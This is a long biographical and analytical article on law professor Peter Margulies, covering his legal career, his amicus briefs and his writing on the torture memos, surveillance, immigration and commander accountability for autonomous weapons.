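# Peter Margulies: career and writing on national security law and autonomous weapons

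## Education, teaching career and legal practice

Peter Margulies is an American law professor who teaches national security law, immigration law and professional responsibility (the ethics rules that bind lawyers) at Roger Williams University in Bristol, Rhode Island. Since the September 11 attacks, he has written mainly on counterterrorism, surveillance and immigration, and more recently on who should be legally responsible when a weapon selects its own targets.

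### From New York to Rhode Island

Margulies earned a BA in history from Colgate University in 1978 and a law degree from Columbia in 1981. At Columbia, he was an articles editor of the *Columbia Journal of Law and Social Problems*. In *A Watchdog on Human Rights*, a profile on the Roger Williams University School of Law website, he says he entered human rights law because of his parents' experiences as refugees.

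Margulies's first job was in mental health law. According to his CV, hosted by Roger Williams University School of Law and current to November 2020, he worked for the Mental Health Information Service in New York from August 1981 to December 1984. He represented psychiatric patients held under the state's mental hygiene and criminal procedure laws, some seeking furlough or release and others fighting attempts to keep them in the hospital. He argued for them in hearings and on appeal, pressed their cases with doctors and state officials, and worked on class actions in state and federal courts. Many of these cases concerned when the state may continue to confine someone it considers dangerous or unwell, an issue he faced again two decades later when he represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

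He then taught at three New York law schools for more than seven years, mostly in clinics, which are small law offices where students handle real cases under a professor's supervision. At New York Law School, from December 1984 to December 1987, Margulies helped design a federal litigation clinic whose students worked on government benefits, special education and disability discrimination. At Hofstra, from January 1988 to August 1989, he supervised a general civil clinic, where immigration cases first appear in his record. As a visiting professor at the City University of New York until July 1992, he built a seminar around representing clients with disabilities and taught legal analysis, negotiation and trial practice through simulated cases.

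Margulies's move to Miami set his later direction. He taught at St. Thomas University from July 1992 to July 2000, where he founded and ran an immigration clinic and coordinated three other clinical programs. The immigration clinic focused on Haitian refugees. Haitians were then fleeing the soldiers who had overthrown President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, and Margulies recalls in the Roger Williams University School of Law profile that outsiders tended to disbelieve their accounts of abuse. He says there that people often judge a refugee's story by whether they see the teller as a friend or an enemy. From 1994 to 1998 he also sat on the Forum for Haitian Justice, a group connected with the Florida congresswoman Carrie Meek.

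Margulies came to Roger Williams University School of Law as a visitor in July 2000 and became a professor of law there in July 2001. He has taught there since, apart from a semester in 2006 as a visitor at St. John's University in Queens, where he taught professional responsibility. As of November 2026, the school's *Law Faculty* page lists him as Professor of Law. The website 911plus gives his title as Distinguished Research Professor, but its entry describes his 2010 book as newly released, so if he held that title, he probably held it around then.

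### Detainees at Guantánamo Bay

Margulies represented two Afghans held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay, working with Jared Goldstein, a colleague at Roger Williams, and litigators from the firm Edwards Angell Palmer & Dodge. This work is most safely dated to around 2010. Roger Williams University School of Law's faculty profile, *Peter S. Margulies*, still describes him as "currently" doing it, but that wording is old. The 911plus entry from about 2010 has nearly the same sentence, and the school's longer profile describes the representation in the past tense.

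Because of his detainee work, Peter Margulies could be confused with Joseph Margulies of Cornell, who was counsel in *Rasul v. Bush*, the 2004 Supreme Court case on whether Guantánamo detainees could challenge their detention in American courts.

### Amicus briefs

Much of his other legal work has been on amicus briefs, which are written arguments filed in a case by people who are not parties to it. These briefs usually give the judges history, expertise or a view of the consequences that the parties' own lawyers may not supply, though judges are free to ignore them. Margulies has acted as counsel on such briefs since 1985, helping to put the arguments into legal form for the scholars, former officials or others who sign them.

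In 2019 the Trump administration issued a rule that denied asylum to people who had traveled through another country, such as Mexico, without applying for asylum there. Advocacy groups sued in *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Barr*, and a district judge blocked the rule. When the government appealed, Margulies, Wadhia and colleagues (2019) supported the challengers in *Brief for Professors of Immigration Law as Amici Curiae*. The brief opens with the disclosures that court rules require: every party consented to the filing, no party's lawyer wrote any of it, and no one except the professors and their counsel paid for it.

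The government relied on a general clause that lets the Attorney General add limits on asylum if they are "consistent with" the rest of the asylum section. Margulies and his colleagues replied that a specific provision takes precedence over a general one, and that Congress had already written two specific provisions on refugees who pass through third countries. One bars people who have "firmly resettled" elsewhere. The professors traced that phrase to the refugee crisis after the Second World War, when officials used it for people who had gained lasting rights in a new country, not for those who had only stopped somewhere on the way. The other provision lets the United States send asylum seekers to a safe third country, but only under an agreement with that country and after a finding that its asylum procedures are full and fair. By the professors' count, the United States had concluded one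 such agreement, with Canada. They argued that the new rule was inconsistent with the statute because it had neither safeguard.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction in 2020. The ruling favored the side Margulies supported, but it is weak evidence that his brief influenced the judges, who also had the challengers' own arguments. There is better evidence that a judge took note of his work in another case. In October 2020, a federal judge in California cited a brief by immigration law teachers, on which Margulies was counsel, when blocking a Department of Homeland Security rule that suspended certain work visas.

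Margulies has sided with the government in terrorism cases at least twice. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* concerned a federal law against giving "material support" to foreign groups that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Under that law, support includes training and expert advice as well as money. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers brought the challenge, the plaintiffs wanted to teach human rights advocacy and peaceful dispute resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey. They argued that the law imposed guilt by association because prosecutors did not have to show that a supporter intended to further violence.

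Margulies was co-counsel on a brief in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* for scholars, attorneys and former public officials. According to a footnote in his article on the case, *Advising Terrorism* (Margulies, 2011), the brief asked the Supreme Court to uphold the law at issue and to carve out safe harbors for journalists, scholars, human rights groups and attorneys. SCOTUSblog lists his group's brief on the Attorney General's side and those of Human Rights Watch and the Carter Center on the other. The Court upheld the law 6–3 in June 2010. The majority allowed Congress to forbid speech coordinated with a designated group and left independent advocacy alone. This gave Margulies a good part of what he had asked for, though he later criticized some of the reasoning.

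His other brief supporting the government, *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Government Officials, Former Military Lawyers, and Scholars* (Margulies and Schoettler, 2014), came in September 2014 in the case of Ali Hamza al Bahlul, a Guantánamo detainee who was contesting his conviction by a military commission. Someone who knew only Margulies's asylum litigation would probably not expect his position in the terrorism cases, or the reverse, though a lawyer who has represented detainees can also consider military commissions lawful.

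The sample is small, and for many of the cases on his CV, Margulies lists the result but not the side he took. One is *Trump v. Hawaii*, in which he was counsel on an amicus brief. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the final version of President Trump's ban on entry from several countries. The ruling was 5-4 and reversed the trend in the lower courts, according to the American Constitution Society's *Trump v. Hawaii and the Future of Presidential Power over Immigration*.

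The remaining cases extend beyond national security law. One is *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that a defense lawyer who fails to warn a client about the immigration consequences of a guilty plea has given constitutionally inadequate help. In Rhode Island, he was counsel on a brief in a 2015 case in which the state's supreme court allowed lawyers, under certain conditions, to quietly help people representing themselves. He also continued to work in disability law. He has advised the National Disability Rights Network on legal ethics since 2005, and in November 2020 he took part in a comment on a New Jersey proposal to stop special education advocates who are not lawyers from speaking in school meetings.

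### Professional offices and military audiences

Margulies chaired the Association of American Law Schools' section on professional responsibility in 2012 and its section on national security law in 2014. At the national security section's program in January 2015, he moderated a panel on surveillance after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. From 2002 to 2005 he served on the Rhode Island Supreme Court committee that revised the state's ethics rules for lawyers. He also organized conferences at Roger Williams on terrorism in 2007, cybersecurity in 2013 and immigration in 2017.

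Margulies has spoken to military audiences, which matters because his later proposals are largely addressed to commanders and the lawyers who advise them. In July 2014 he spoke at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, on conspiracy charges in military commissions, and he returned in February 2015 for a workshop on technology and the future of the law of war. In October 2017 he spoke at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point on using artificial intelligence to comply with the law of war. He addressed U.S. Cyber Command on cybersecurity and the separation of powers in March 2019, and NATO's cyber defense center on autonomous cyber capabilities in October 2020. These talks and workshops show that military institutions wanted to hear from him, but not that any of them adopted his ideas.

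### The law that governs how wars are fought

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. It binds both sides equally, whichever started the war. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states because they have long treated it as binding.

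The starting point is the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A driver delivering ammunition to a firing position can be targeted, but a baker whose customers include soldiers cannot, and the cases in between are much disputed.

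An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful under the principle of distinction. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside an apartment block. The truck is a lawful target, but the blast may kill residents, who are not. The rule of proportionality bans the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so applying the rule takes judgment. The attack is assessed by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so unexpectedly high civilian casualties do not by themselves prove a violation.

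Even if the strike on the truck would pass the proportionality test, the commander must also take feasible precautions, meaning the practicable steps that would spare civilians. These include checking that the target is what it seems to be, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, warning civilians when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If the truck will be on an empty road in an hour and waiting brings no military disadvantage, the commander should wait. The meaning of "feasible" is open to dispute because it depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations.

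A state is responsible for any breach of these rules by its forces. Individuals face criminal liability only for serious violations, and usually only if they acted with intent or knowledge. Someone who orders a war crime is liable for the order itself. Under command responsibility, a commander who gave no such order can also be liable. Prosecutors have to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, knew or should have known of it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

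The best-known early case is Tomoyuki Yamashita's. He was a Japanese general whose troops massacred civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death in 1945, and the Supreme Court let the judgment stand the next year, although Yamashita maintained that he had not known of the killings. Courts have since disagreed about how much reason a commander must have had to suspect crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute uses "should have known" for military commanders, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the commander had information that gave notice of the crimes. Both tests require a crime by a subordinate, which rules out acts by a machine because a machine cannot commit a crime.

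## Writing on counterterrorism, surveillance, immigration and lawyers' ethics

Margulies wrote for more than a decade about the responsibility of officials, especially the lawyers who advise a president on what the law allows, before he turned to autonomous weapons. He often began by rejecting both sides of a debate. In *The Emerging Power of Context over Conventional Wisdom* (2008), Margulies and Laura Corbin, a new graduate of his law school, sorted scholarship on the legal response to September 11 into two camps. One held that the law before the attacks had already given the government all the flexibility it needed. The other, made up of people who defended the Bush administration or had helped design its policies, regarded legal constraints as something America's enemies exploit. Margulies and Corbin thought neither camp addressed the problem adequately, though they admitted in a footnote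 that they had described the first in broad generalizations.

They were introducing a symposium, and their praise for one contributor, Robert Chesney, suggests the middle position they had in mind. Chesney had written about the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. He welcomed a bill that would make judges examine the evidence themselves, but objected that it might let opposing lawyers learn of material that a judge later found to be privileged.

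### The lawyers behind the torture memos

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) writes legal opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. In August 2002 it advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Officials relied on this and related opinions, which became known as the torture memos, to approve harsh interrogations of suspected terrorists. The OLC had taken the language of its definition from a statute on emergency health benefits. In *True Believers at Law*, Margulies (2008) thought the analogy would be funny if so much had not depended on it.

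Margulies blamed the memos on a type of lawyer he calls an issue entrepreneur, who promotes one idea and discounts whatever counts against it. He argued that such lawyers do well because simple theories attract attention and people remember a single principle more easily than a list of factors. In a crisis, a qualified view can also sound weak or even disloyal. After September 11 the simple idea was "lawfare", the claim that enemies use international law to constrain the United States. Margulies associated this idea with John Yoo, who drafted the 2002 memo, and Jack Goldsmith, who later ran OLC and withdrew the memo. He credited Goldsmith with great courage for withdrawing it but complained that Goldsmith still considered the interrogations legal.

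Margulies argued, against the lawfare critics, that legal limits can make a president stronger. A country's reputation helps it win allies without force. Officials tend to undervalue that reputation in an emergency, and the law makes them consider it. He pointed out that Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and Kennedy all considered international law and still acted decisively. These examples show that a president can do both, but not that legal restraint made the three succeed.

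His account of the lawyers' influence has a similar gap. He conceded that some of the policies would have come about without them, and he described officials who wanted to hire people who disdained legal limits. If officials chose the lawyers for their views, the lawyers' ideology explains less than he suggests.

In a separate symposium piece, Margulies described the memos as a conflict between the roles of advocate, who argues for the client's position, and adviser, who gives an accurate account of current law. The symposium's contributors held that OLC lawyers are advisers and that those who wrote the memos had failed in that duty.

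In 2008 Margulies found fault with every available remedy for lawyers who fail in their duty. Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom the military had held as an enemy combatant, was suing Yoo for damages. Margulies thought Padilla's legal obstacles "significant, but perhaps not insurmountable", but he worried that the suit would focus on one unpopular professor instead of a fault in the system. He also expected little from professional discipline. The ethics rules forbid lawyers to assist conduct that they *know* to be criminal, and a lawyer who sincerely believes a bad legal theory may not know that the conduct is criminal.

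Later events justified much of his pessimism. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that Yoo was immune from Padilla's suit. The Justice Department's ethics office found that Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it in 2010 and said the memos showed poor judgment.

Margulies also assessed two other proposals, both for reforming OLC itself. Veterans of the office from the Clinton years had drawn up voluntary guidelines, which he considered valuable but weak. He thought people would forget such aspirations in an emergency, and Republicans would feel no obligation to follow the guidelines because nearly everyone who wrote them had served Democrats. Neal Katyal, a law professor, wanted to give much of OLC's advisory work to an independent tribunal inside the executive branch. Margulies objected that a tribunal would be too slow for something like the Cuban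 Missile Crisis, that nobody would have a reliable reason to argue against the president, and that a president who disliked its rulings could ask the White House counsel instead.

### When a president may depart from the law

In the most contentious part of the article, Margulies also criticized the Clinton veterans' guidelines as too strict. Under the guidelines, OLC should give the president the "best" view of the law. Margulies replied that if "best" means most accurate, the president will sometimes need to act on a different view. He called his alternative "dialogic equipoise." He took "equipoise" from his earlier work, in which he argued that lawyers must balance service to a client against the integrity of the legal system.

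Under this model, Margulies would let a government lawyer approve an action that conflicts with the most accurate reading of a statute or international law, on two conditions. The first, tailoring, requires that the action be a small, temporary departure with a clear way to end it, and that the lawyer rest it on the narrowest available claim of presidential power. The second, transparency, requires that the president disclose the action and discuss it with Congress, other parts of the government and the public.

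His main example is Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes the government justify holding someone. In April 1861 Confederate sympathizers in Maryland were attacking Union troops and burning the railroad bridges north of Baltimore, which threatened to cut off Washington. Congress had adjourned, and Lincoln suspended habeas corpus along the route from Philadelphia to the capital. He kept the suspension in place after Chief Justice Roger Taney held that only Congress could suspend it. Lincoln had already called Congress into special session for July 4, and when it met he explained his actions and asked it to ratify his wartime measures. He argued that the president's duty to see the laws carried out covers the laws as a whole, so it could be right to break one law rather than let all the others fail.

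Margulies thought that only the first months of Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus met the test, and that Lincoln should have let it lapse once Congress was in session and Maryland was calmer. Lincoln kept it in place, and the government went on to detain about 13,000 citizens with minimal legal process, many of them for voicing doubts about the war. Margulies concluded that a government can start an intrusive measure far more easily than it can end one. This also counts against his model, because a lawyer can insist on an exit strategy when approving an action but cannot make the president use it.

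The transparency condition is also loose. Margulies counts Kennedy's blockade of Cuba as a success, although he concedes it probably did not qualify as self-defense under international law. Kennedy's advisers debated the blockade intensely, and the administration consulted allies and went to the Organization of American States. But Congress had little part in the decision, and Margulies remarks that its members might have pressed for something more aggressive. If a president can satisfy the condition by choosing whom to consult, it will not restrain one who chooses badly. Margulies cites the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet's objection that disclosure and later ratification impose only weak duties.

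Margulies says a lawyer may not approve torture even once, as a small departure, because the Convention against Torture bans it without exception. He adds that torture differs in kind from detention. Detention can be measured in days and ended by releasing the prisoner, whereas people's tolerance for pain varies and the psychological damage of torture may never heal. His case depends mainly on the treaty ban. The contrast with detention would not be enough by itself, because missile strikes are also irreversible and the law permits some of them.

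To enforce the model, Margulies proposed giving lawyers presumptive protection from criminal charges and damages suits only if they publish their opinions. He compared this to the rules for companies, under which responsibility shifts to investors once a company discloses bad news on time. He also proposed new ethics rules requiring national security lawyers to deal openly with legal authority against their position. Because the CIA had destroyed recordings of its interrogations, he wanted inspectors general, the officials who investigate their own agencies, to help decide which documents agencies must keep.

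The protection gives lawyers a reason to publish. It helps least with classified programs, where the lawyer may have no power to publish and the temptation to stretch the law is probably greatest.

The book that followed, *Law's Detour: Justice Displaced in the Bush Administration* (Margulies 2010), covers much more of the government. It treats the torture memos as one of several "detours" around the ordinary legal process. Others include Guantánamo, the dismissal of federal prosecutors who did not suit the administration's political needs, immigration raids that separated families, and the screening of applicants for civil service jobs. The publisher's description, on Woodslane's page for the book, acknowledges that a government needs flexibility against real threats, but lists the consequences of the detours as distraction from urgent priorities, a tarnished reputation, and harm to voting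 and civil rights.

Outside evidence strongly supports the book's argument about hiring. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2008 that officials had broken the law by screening applicants for their politics. But the book's charge is so broad that a single explanation is harder to sustain. Presidents may avoid scrutiny because they want loyal prosecutors or because they fear another attack.

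### Surveillance by machine

Secrecy is an even harder problem in surveillance, where publishing the details can defeat the purpose. Intelligence agencies collect far more messages than analysts can read, so software sorts them first. The simplest software searches for a known term, such as a suspect's email address. A machine-learning system learns patterns from earlier examples and picks out messages or people that fit them, including people nobody had suspected. An analyst may see only the small share that the software selects, so the legal question is whether the agency has intruded on people whose messages only the software scanned.

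In *Surveillance By Algorithm* (2016), Margulies again took a position between two camps. The "state-centric" camp says access by a machine is no more intrusive than a dog seeing someone step out of the shower. It also says the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, does not bind a state when it acts abroad. The critics say access by a machine is as invasive as access by a person, and that foreigners overseas deserve the same protection as people at home.

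Margulies agrees with the critics that the treaty applies abroad and that machines can do harm. What he calls ontological harm is the loss of spontaneity under surveillance, which can happen even if no analyst ever reads a person's messages. Consequential harm occurs when an error spreads through databases such as no-fly lists. Consequential harm is the better answer to the comparison with the dog, since a dog cannot cause anyone to be barred from a flight. Ontological harm depends on people knowing or suspecting that they are being watched, so a program that stayed completely secret would not cause it. After Snowden's disclosures, though, few people could be confident that no such program existed.

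Margulies would give governments more latitude than the critics would. In *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Margulies thinks the court went too far. He argues that human rights law gives states some deference when they face a threat such as ISIS, and that the UN Security Council had urged states to deny terrorists safe havens. In return for that deference, he would require machine searches abroad to be tailored to compelling purposes, scientifically validated and open to independent review.

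Validation may be the hardest of these safeguards to satisfy, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose 100 plotters are hidden among 100 million people, and a system catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. An agency could truthfully describe this system as more than 99 percent accurate, even though nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. Validation protects people only if reviewers ask about the false alarms and what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

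European rulings since then have been mixed. The court that decided *Schrems* struck down the replacement arrangement in 2020. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, allowed bulk interception in principle but required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorization at the start. It also held that privacy rights apply from the first automated stage and that the intrusion grows as the process moves toward human examination. This holding is close to Margulies's position and counters the critics who treat machine and human access as equally intrusive.

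Some American lawyers would still make human observation the test. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review* on the main American program for surveillance of foreigners abroad, proposes that the threshold for judging automated steps be whether a human can observe the result. Courts would find this rule easier to apply, but it does not account for the loss of spontaneity that Margulies counts as harm, and it would cover a database error only when a person could see it.

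Margulies returned to oversight in a 2021 article on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*. Under that 1978 law, the government applies in secret to a special court for permission to monitor suspected foreign agents. The target does not know about the application and cannot object, so the judges depend heavily on the government's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign.

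The article's subtitle refers to the "internal separation of powers", a phrase Katyal had used for checks inside the executive branch. In 2008 Margulies objected that nobody would argue against the president in Katyal's tribunal, and that objection also has some force against the FISA court. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side, but it does so in only a small share of cases. Officials who check an application before it reaches a judge can therefore catch mistakes that the court would probably miss. But they work for the government that wants the surveillance, so the weak point of any internal check is their independence.

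His enthusiasm for transparency has limits when it comes to surveillance. In 2019 he published an article on the drawbacks of publicly disclosing FISA requests. Someone can consistently favor publishing the government's legal opinions but worry about publishing its surveillance requests, because an opinion shows how the government reads the law, while a request may reveal whom it is watching and how.

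### Presidential discretion in immigration

Immigration law gives presidents broad powers but also sets specific rules for using them. In *True Believers at Law*, Margulies praised a 2003 opinion by Patrick Philbin, an OLC lawyer under Bush, which concluded that the immigration service could hold a person awaiting deportation beyond the usual 90 days. Philbin reasoned that careful checks served the statute's foreign policy and security aims, and that the statute already let the government refuse to send someone to a country if doing so would harm the United States. OLC published the opinion, so Congress could examine it. Margulies would treat inaction by Congress as acquiescence, which gives the president's position some weight in court. Inaction is weak evidence of consent, however, because Congress fails to act on most things.

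His 2019 brief against the Trump administration's asylum rule rested on a stricter reading, in which specific limits from Congress overrode a general grant of power. The two positions are compatible if the first statute left a gap and the second did not, but the parties' dispute is usually over whether a statute has a gap.

Margulies wrote several articles on two Obama administration immigration policies, which help show whether he treats presidents of both parties consistently. In 2012 the administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which gave renewable two-year protection from deportation to people who had come to the country as children. In 2014 it announced a program for about four million people, mostly parents of citizens and permanent residents, but the courts blocked it before it began. The titles of two of his 2015 articles refer to the "boundaries" of executive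 discretion and the "bounds" of agency discretion.

Immigration policies from both parties meet some of the criteria he designed for national security in 2008 and fail others. Obama announced both of his programs openly, and DACA's two-year terms made it easier to end, but a program for four million people is much harder to call a small departure. The final version of Trump's travel ban was also public, but it had no end date.

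In the title of a 2019 article on the travel ban, Margulies called for "taking statutory context seriously", which is also the method of his asylum brief. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside Trump's decision to end DACA because officials had not properly considered how people had built their lives around the policy. Margulies wrote about the ruling for the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, published annually by a libertarian institute, and took part of his title from the Court's statement that the government should turn "square corners" in dealing with the public.

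Margulies has been harder on Republicans, with a book on Bush and litigation against Trump. In 2008 he explained the imbalance, at least for government lawyers, by writing that Republicans tend to see the permanent bureaucracy as Democratic territory and so bring in lawyers with an agenda to fight it. A skeptic could call that explanation convenient. Margulies has also approved of Philbin, criticized the Clinton veterans and, in a 2017 article, called Obama's legacy on surveillance and cybersecurity "conflicted". He applies much the same method to both parties, but that does not show he is equally severe with both.

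### Casebook and public commentary

Margulies wrote the law school casebook *National Security Law: Principles and Policy* with Geoffrey Corn, Eric Talbot Jensen and Jimmy Gurulé. The second edition came out in 2019. Corn and Jensen had practical experience of military operations as Army lawyers, and Gurulé had experience combating terrorist financing as a senior Treasury official after September 11.

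Margulies also writes for *Lawfare*, a website on national security law that Goldsmith and Chesney founded with the journalist Benjamin Wittes in 2010. He had earlier attacked the idea the site is named after, and one of its founders was among his main targets. His *Lawfare* page identifies him as the author of *Law's Detour*, and Just Security, a national security site based at New York University, also lists him as an author. In one *Lawfare* post, which a data privacy blog republished, Margulies gave his impressions of a meeting at the National Security Agency with academics and civil society groups.

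Margulies has also commented on politics more broadly. The *Peter Margulies* page of the podcast Tatter lists a 2018 conversation about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination and a November 2020 conversation about Trump's resistance to the presidential transition.

Margulies made his main arguments about military AI in specialist publications. Roger Williams University School of Law's list of his work includes a 2017 chapter on command responsibility for autonomous weapons and a 2019 chapter on using artificial intelligence to improve compliance with international humanitarian law. In 2020 he published an article on autonomous cyber operations in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the Naval War College.

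## Who answers for an autonomous weapon: the dynamic diligence standard

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Prosecutors could charge a soldier who knowingly destroyed a bus full of civilians, and perhaps also a commander who should have prevented it. But if the weapon's software selected the bus, there may be nobody who knew that civilians were on board.

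### The accountability gap

Lawyers call this problem the accountability gap. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that most possible defendants would escape liability. Trying the weapon itself would be useless. A machine has no intentions and would not fear a conviction or be aware of it, and international criminal courts try only human beings. A commander would be directly responsible only if he or she meant to use the weapon to commit a crime, which would be rare.

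Human Rights Watch argued that command responsibility would fail too, although it looks more promising because an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier in some ways. A machine cannot commit the underlying crime. Even if a court overlooked that, the commander might have been unable to foresee the particular unlawful act, or to stop it if communications failed or the weapon acted too fast, and punishing the machine afterward would make no sense.

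Civil suits would not fill the gap either. The United States military is immune from claims over wartime combat and acts in foreign countries, and contractors that build to government specifications have similar protection. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims but would not condemn anyone. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted a treaty banning the weapons. It doubted that limits on their use would hold, because defenders of cluster munitions had talked of firing them at military targets in an empty desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas.

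### Putting the weapon in the subordinate's place

Margulies thought the law could hold commanders responsible for autonomous weapons, and he set out how in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017), a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*. Hua's *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) explains that Margulies based his dynamic diligence standard on command responsibility and treated the weapon as the subordinate. The commander then answers for the weapon roughly as they would for their troops.

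According to *Killer Robots*, a Reason magazine article that quotes the chapter, Margulies called the commander's liability "a logical refinement of current law" because the commander has power and access to information, and benefits most directly from what the weapon can do in war. Power and information are good reasons to blame a commander, since they suggest that he or she could have acted differently. The benefit is a weaker reason, because although it might justify making an army pay for the damage, criminal courts do not normally convict people for having gained from something that went wrong.

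The change is also larger than "refinement" suggests. The International Criminal Court's statute bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy, so the court probably could not treat a machine as a subordinate unless states amended the statute. A single country could move faster by making its commanders liable for acts that would have been crimes if a person had done them intentionally. American military law already punishes officers for neglecting their duties, even if no subordinate committed a crime, though a conviction for neglect carries far less stigma than one for a war crime.

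Even with such a law, the commander's duty to punish would no longer apply, because nobody can punish software. After a bad strike, an officer can withdraw the weapon or have engineers correct it, but those steps only prevent further bad strikes.

According to Reason, Margulies suggested that armed forces put autonomous weapons under a separate command, whose officers would need a deep understanding of the weapons' limitations. This would make prevention more realistic, and it partly answers Human Rights Watch's objection that commanders would lack the technical knowledge to foresee an unlawful act. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes tractors for towed artillery in two of every hundred sightings at dusk. A specialist who sends it over farmland at that hour, with nobody checking its targets, should have known what might happen, whereas an ordinary brigade commander might never have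 seen the test results.

The tractor case is easy because someone had already found the fault. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that foresight is much harder to prove when a weapon keeps learning, misreads a sensor or malfunctions. It cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's observation that more complex weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably. A court could respond by asking whether the commander should have foreseen that kind of failure, even if not the exact act. This approach would hold responsible an officer who used a weapon in conditions that nobody had tested. It would not cover failures that careful testing had given no hint of, but in those cases it is hard to see what the commander did wrong.

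Justice in Conflict also doubts that a machine can be a subordinate. Some writers avoid this problem by treating the weapon as a tool whose users are responsible for their own decisions. Schieman expects people to share responsibility for what these machines do, much as they always have in war, but with greater demands on their foresight and competence. The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law* reports a similar argument by the scholar Trumbull that accountability shifts from the soldier with the gun to the people who develop and deploy the weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as one of many weapons, including long-range artillery and strategic bombers, that have distanced those who use force from those it harms. On that view, the technology does not fundamentally change who is morally responsible.

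These arguments are more convincing about blame than about proof. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* points out that inscrutable algorithms make it hard to prove intent or negligence by developers or military leaders. Criminal law leaves a similar gap when humans fire the weapons. A pilot who attacks a bus after reasonably mistaking it for a troop carrier commits no war crime. Autonomous weapons widen this gap if they cause more of these excusable mistakes, or mistakes that investigators cannot explain.

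### Control that shifts with the risk

If holding commanders liable after the fact is this difficult, much depends on what they must do beforehand. Many critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, and Hua notes that it is not part of existing IHL. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) called on states to ban weapons without such control, on the grounds that human control protects human dignity, helps armies comply with the law and makes it easier to hold someone accountable. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller uses the doctrine of that name as a model for defining the control a human should have.

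Roff and Moyes (2016) set out a demanding version of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. In Hua's account, they would require a human to make a legal judgment about each attack, so a weapon could not go from one attack to the next on its own. They worried that people who set only the broad plan would know too little about the time and place in which the weapon would act.

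Margulies's standard, dynamic diligence, is looser. It lets control move between human and machine according to risk. Hua describes two capabilities that the weapon must have:

- In riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, it must be able to ask for human review before it attacks.
- Humans must be able to override it at any time.

A weapon guarding a convoy might therefore shoot down drones over open desert without human approval, but at the edge of a town it would send its proposed target to an officer and wait for approval.

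The request for review is the less reliable of the two safeguards because it depends on the weapon's own estimate of the risk. Suppose designers program the weapon to request review whenever it calculates more than a 5 percent chance that a target is civilian. If it wrongly puts the chance that the bus is civilian at 1 percent, it will not request review. Commanders could reduce this danger by basing review on location instead, for example by requiring it for every attack inside city limits.

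The override also has limits. Hua cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that people cannot meaningfully intervene when a machine has better information than they do or acts too quickly for them to control. An officer overseeing a system that makes hundreds of calculations a second may be able to stop it but not know when to do so.

Margulies did not require a human to approve every attack, for two reasons. First, IHL requires only feasible precautions, and waiting for approval may not be feasible when a few seconds decide whether the attack succeeds. Second, human involvement does not always protect civilians, which Hua finds the more persuasive reason. Margulies called it an empirical question whether human input is "a precaution against civilian casualties or an added risk factor". People make targeting errors when they are angry or frightened, and even calm people make them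 through ordinary lapses in reasoning. He concluded that a weapon must allow human intervention, but that IHL would not require anyone to intervene if the weapon "could do the job as well or better".

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, cited by Reason, makes the same case for machines, arguing that a robot does not need to protect itself and so can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is a civilian. Human Rights Watch agreed in 2015 that machines would feel neither fear nor anger, but said they would also lack compassion, which it considers a key safeguard against killing civilians.

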